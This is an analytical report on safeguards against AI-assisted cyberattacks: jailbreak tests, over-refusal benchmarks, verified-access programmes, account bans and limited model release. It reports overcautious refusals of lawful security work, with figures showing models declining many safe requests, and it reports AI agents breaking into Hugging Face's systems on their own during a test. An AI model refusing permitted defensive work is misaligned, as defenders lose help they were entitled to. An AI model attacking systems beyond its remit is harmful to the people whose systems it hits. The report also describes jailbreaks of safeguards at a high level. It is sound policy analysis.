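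AISI's newest published findings on cyber safeguards come from its June 2026 tests of Fable 5, reported in Anthropic's system card for the model. Within a few hours, the testers had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but couldn't reliably get it to complete a long task. AISI called these results interim and warned that the times don't measure how robust Fable 5 is relative to other models, because the testers had little time and had to adapt their methods to long agent tasks.

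Two days of expert work would put off most people who want a keylogger, but a criminal group could easily put in that effort. Much of the work also goes into finding the method, and once somebody publishes it, others can use it in minutes. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks therefore scores how easily an attacker could obtain the method and how much work it takes to turn it into an attack, as well as how much new ability it gives and how many tasks it works on. Automation can also reduce the work of finding a method. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems.

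Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make them so slow and difficult to develop that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale. A classifier that delays an attacker for two days is therefore much more useful if the company notices the attempts in that time.

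## How can lawful security work be allowed without helping attackers?

A filter that slows down attackers also slows down people whose lawful work resembles an attack. Providers can try to make the filter more precise, or use information outside the prompt, such as who the user is and what else they have asked for.

### Measuring over-refusal

Over-refusal means declining a request that the model could have answered safely. *OR-Bench* (2024), a set of test requests for this problem, gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. Researchers collect harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and calculate:

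false refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ harmless requests tested

*CyberSecEval 2* (2024) proposed measuring how often models refuse borderline cybersecurity requests. Several models refused fewer than 15 percent of them, but CodeLlama-70B refused 70 percent. That model probably looked safe in MalwareBench partly because it refused so many requests of every kind. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes the same problem with encoded prompts. A 99 percent refusal rate on harmful encoded prompts could mean that Llama-3.1-8B recognised the harm or that it refused anything encoded, and only tests with harmless encoded prompts can distinguish the two. Artificial Analysis gives credit for answering harmless requests in its Safety Index for a similar reason.

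Invented requests may not resemble real work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale Labs, 2026) examines 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defended live systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent of them, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6 percent. The models refused most often when asked to strengthen a system's defences (43.8 percent) or analyse malware (34.3 percent). The researchers counted vague advice as a refusal, so outright refusals were rarer than these figures.

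Their evidence that claiming authorisation makes models refuse more often is weaker than it looks. The models refused 21.8 percent of prompts with such a claim and 11.6 percent of the others, but the published rates imply that only about 6 percent of prompts made the claim, and those may have concerned more sensitive tasks. The refusal rate fell to 13.7 percent when the claim was removed, which is better evidence, although a model may also answer a prompt on a second try after refusing it on the first.

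Those models date from 2024, and some current ones block far more. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) made three requests about each of 430 pieces of software with known flaws: find and explain a flaw, write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and write a working exploit. Three security experts rated how much each proof of concept would help an attacker. The researchers classed the explanations and the 157 less dangerous proofs of concept as safe, and everything else as risky.

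Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28 and 62 percent of the safe ones. All five refused every proof of concept, even those of little use to an attacker. GPT-6 Astra did best of the five, answering 72.4 percent of the safe requests. A model that explained every flaw but never demonstrated one would have answered 73.3 percent, so Astra's result didn't require any judgement about which demonstrations were dangerous. Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.6 percent, so it refused almost half the requests that involved only finding and explaining a flaw. These figures somewhat overstate the burden on users, because the researchers also counted a request as refused when the service passed it to a weaker model, which might have answered it.

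Greater precision would help, but experts don't fully agree on where the line is. When Saebo and colleagues compared pairs of expert ratings for the same proof of concept, both ratings fell on the same side 82 percent of the time. The researchers also found that adding a plausible context to requests, such as a penetration test for a client, didn't help. Opus 5.5 answered fewer safe requests, GPT-5.6 Terra answered more risky ones, and the other three models in that test changed little.

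*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests judging requests by their content. Developers would estimate how much an answer would contribute to an attack, how risky that attack is, how technically complex the request is, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often lawful users make such requests.

### Why a good filter mostly blocks lawful users

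Suppose a service receives 100,000 security requests and 1 in 1,000 is malicious. A filter that catches 95 percent of the malicious requests stops 95 of the 100. If it wrongly blocks 2 percent of the other 99,900, it also turns away 1,998 lawful requests, or about 21 for each malicious one it stops. In general, if m is the malicious share:

lawful requests blocked per malicious request stopped = false refusal rate × (1 − m) ÷ (catch rate × m)

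If the filter caught every malicious request, it would still block 20 lawful requests for each malicious one, down from 21. Cutting the false refusal rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent would reduce that to about one. The share of requests that are malicious matters just as much. If it were 1 in 100, the original filter would block only about two lawful requests for each malicious one.

The filter can still be worth using even if it blocks 21 lawful requests for every malicious one. Most of the lawful users may lose only a minute rewording their request, while the malicious request might have led to a breach at a hospital. But a minute's delay matters much more to someone trying to stop an attack in progress.

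### Verified access

A provider can reduce wrongful blocks by checking who its users are and exempting verified users from the filter. If half the lawful requests in the example came from verified users, and no attacker passed the check, the filter would block 999 lawful requests instead of 1,998 and still stop 95 malicious ones.

OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with $10 million in credits for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the two current tiers in August. Anthropic's counterpart, the *Cyber Verification Program*, has had three tiers since October.

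| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | GPT-5.6 Sol without its outside cyber filters, for defensive work |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | GPT-5.6-Cyber, for vulnerability research, checking exploits and security testing |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis and checking flaws |
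| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

Both companies check identity, limit what approved users may do and monitor their use. Anthropic reviews applications for its top tier together with the US government. In every tier, it prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

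Verification establishes who someone is, but not whether a network's owner has agreed to a test. An auditor who wants to test a client's Wi-Fi would need Red Team Access and a separate approval for client work. Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test beforehand, but it has to rely on their word. Verification gives the provider a named person or company to hold responsible if that confirmation is false.

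OpenAI's own test compared how often its models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together, under different access tiers. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent with the usual safeguards and 2.0 percent with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent. Removing the outside filters made almost no difference to these requests because the model's own refusal training still stopped it. Saebo and colleagues attributed 99.5 percent of the closed models' refusals to providers' filters and switches to weaker models, but OpenAI's results suggest that some of those models might have refused anyway.

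OpenAI's test provides little evidence about the everyday defensive work that Daybreak Blue is meant for, and it measures whether a model responds, not whether the response makes anyone safer. The evidence of benefit is mostly anecdotal. An executive at the security company SpecterOps said GPT-5.6-Cyber had finished work in under a day that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI's own researchers used it to find a serious flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, which Google has fixed. Neither company's account of its programme includes the number of approved users who misused their access, which is needed to judge the risk.

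### What identity checks cost

An individual applying for Anthropic's approval needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic also requires approved users to let it retain their data by default, so that it can look for misuse. Organisations that are already exempt from data retention can keep that exemption for internal work. OpenAI's guidance on Trusted Access said that approval doesn't include "zero data retention". Security work often involves a client's passwords, unpublished flaws and stolen files, so retention can expose people who never agreed to it.

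The checks also favour established organisations. Anthropic limits individuals to its lowest tier and excludes its free plan. A small testing firm with no recognised accreditation, membership or published finding must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers, which a capable newcomer could easily fail to do. Daybreak Red is open to individuals, but OpenAI selects applicants partly on how much it thinks they could strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

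Money is another barrier to lawful security work. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. That should help a hospital or a water company, but not a hobbyist testing a home router.

Looser checks would also be risky, because a stolen account with verified access is more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys since September, and Anthropic makes organisations replace their access keys at least every seven days. These precautions are reasonable, but they make joining more work.

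### Monitoring and account bans

Users with verified access face fewer filters, so monitoring activity across many sessions makes that access safer to offer. Banning one attacker can also help to catch others. Guru and colleagues explain that Anthropic used its study of 832 banned accounts to update its classifiers and extend its probes to behaviour typical of the most dangerous users.

But the detection has to be quick, because a ban the next day would have been too late for some victims. Anthropic reports that criminals took full control of one victim's cloud systems about three hours after starting with a single stolen developer token, and that in another case they went from first access to bulk data theft within hours.

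Banned users can also return or switch to another provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian influence operation that had returned to ChatGPT and seemed to be writing prompts for other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. In such cases no single provider sees the whole operation, so sharing information with competitors and the authorities becomes more important. Anthropic says it shared intelligence on its recent cases where appropriate.

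### Limited release

A company can also withhold its strongest model from the public. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations under Project Glasswing so they could fix important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that no company yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in June, which all had to meet security requirements.

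Within about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic itself also scanned open-source software. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos had rated serious. They confirmed that 90.6 percent were real, but only 62.4 percent were as serious as Mythos had estimated.

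Finding flaws protects people only once someone fixes them. Of 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by late May, developers had patched only 75. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called the lack of patches weird and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic explained that it was early in the usual 90-day disclosure period, that it had probably missed some patches, and that volunteer developers were overwhelmed. Some had asked it to slow down. This explanation is plausible, and publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers, but withholding the details meant that outsiders couldn't check the results when they mattered most.

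Limited release also seems to have given defenders a short head start of roughly six months, which is useful only to the extent that they used it for patching. Anthropic released Fable 5, with its cyber safeguards, in June, about two months after Glasswing began. By October anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has similar cyber abilities to Claude Mythos 5.

### Whom do the barriers slow down?

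Defenders complain that the barriers hold them back while attackers use something else. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. The best-documented case is from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 AI agents broke into its systems, and its staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), hosted models blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff instead ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished the analysis in hours.

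This is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct urgent defensive work, though Hugging Face doesn't say how much time it lost. The incident is not evidence that criminals prefer open-weight models, because the intruders were OpenAI's own models, acting on their own during an internal test. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It recommended having a capable open-weight model ready before an incident, which is sensible advice for companies with the hardware but much harder for small companies to follow.

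The claim that attackers have an alternative is well supported. In Saebo and colleagues' test, three open-weight models refused between zero and ten of 1,290 requests, and completed 59 to 64 percent of the risky tasks that the researchers could check automatically. An attacker wouldn't need powerful hardware, since the researchers used all three models through a commercial service.

It is less clear whether attackers switch. The espionage group and the ShinyHunters affiliates in Anthropic's report kept using Claude even though Anthropic could read their conversations, so they presumably found it worth the risk. But Anthropic can't see the attackers who left. None of its cyber cases up to August involved Fable or Mythos, though Fable had been public for less than three months by then. Anthropic says the safeguards on both models greatly reduce the harm they can do. If those safeguards pushed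 attackers onto weaker Claude models, they hindered the attackers without stopping the attacks.

Providers have a stronger case when they argue that barriers expose misuse, because an attacker who has to keep trying sends more suspicious requests. Anthropic could warn the authorities about the espionage group because the group used accounts that Anthropic could inspect. Overblocking weakens this advantage too if it drives lawful testers to open-weight models. Providers then no longer see what normal security work looks like, and have more trouble telling the remaining attackers from the few defenders who stayed.
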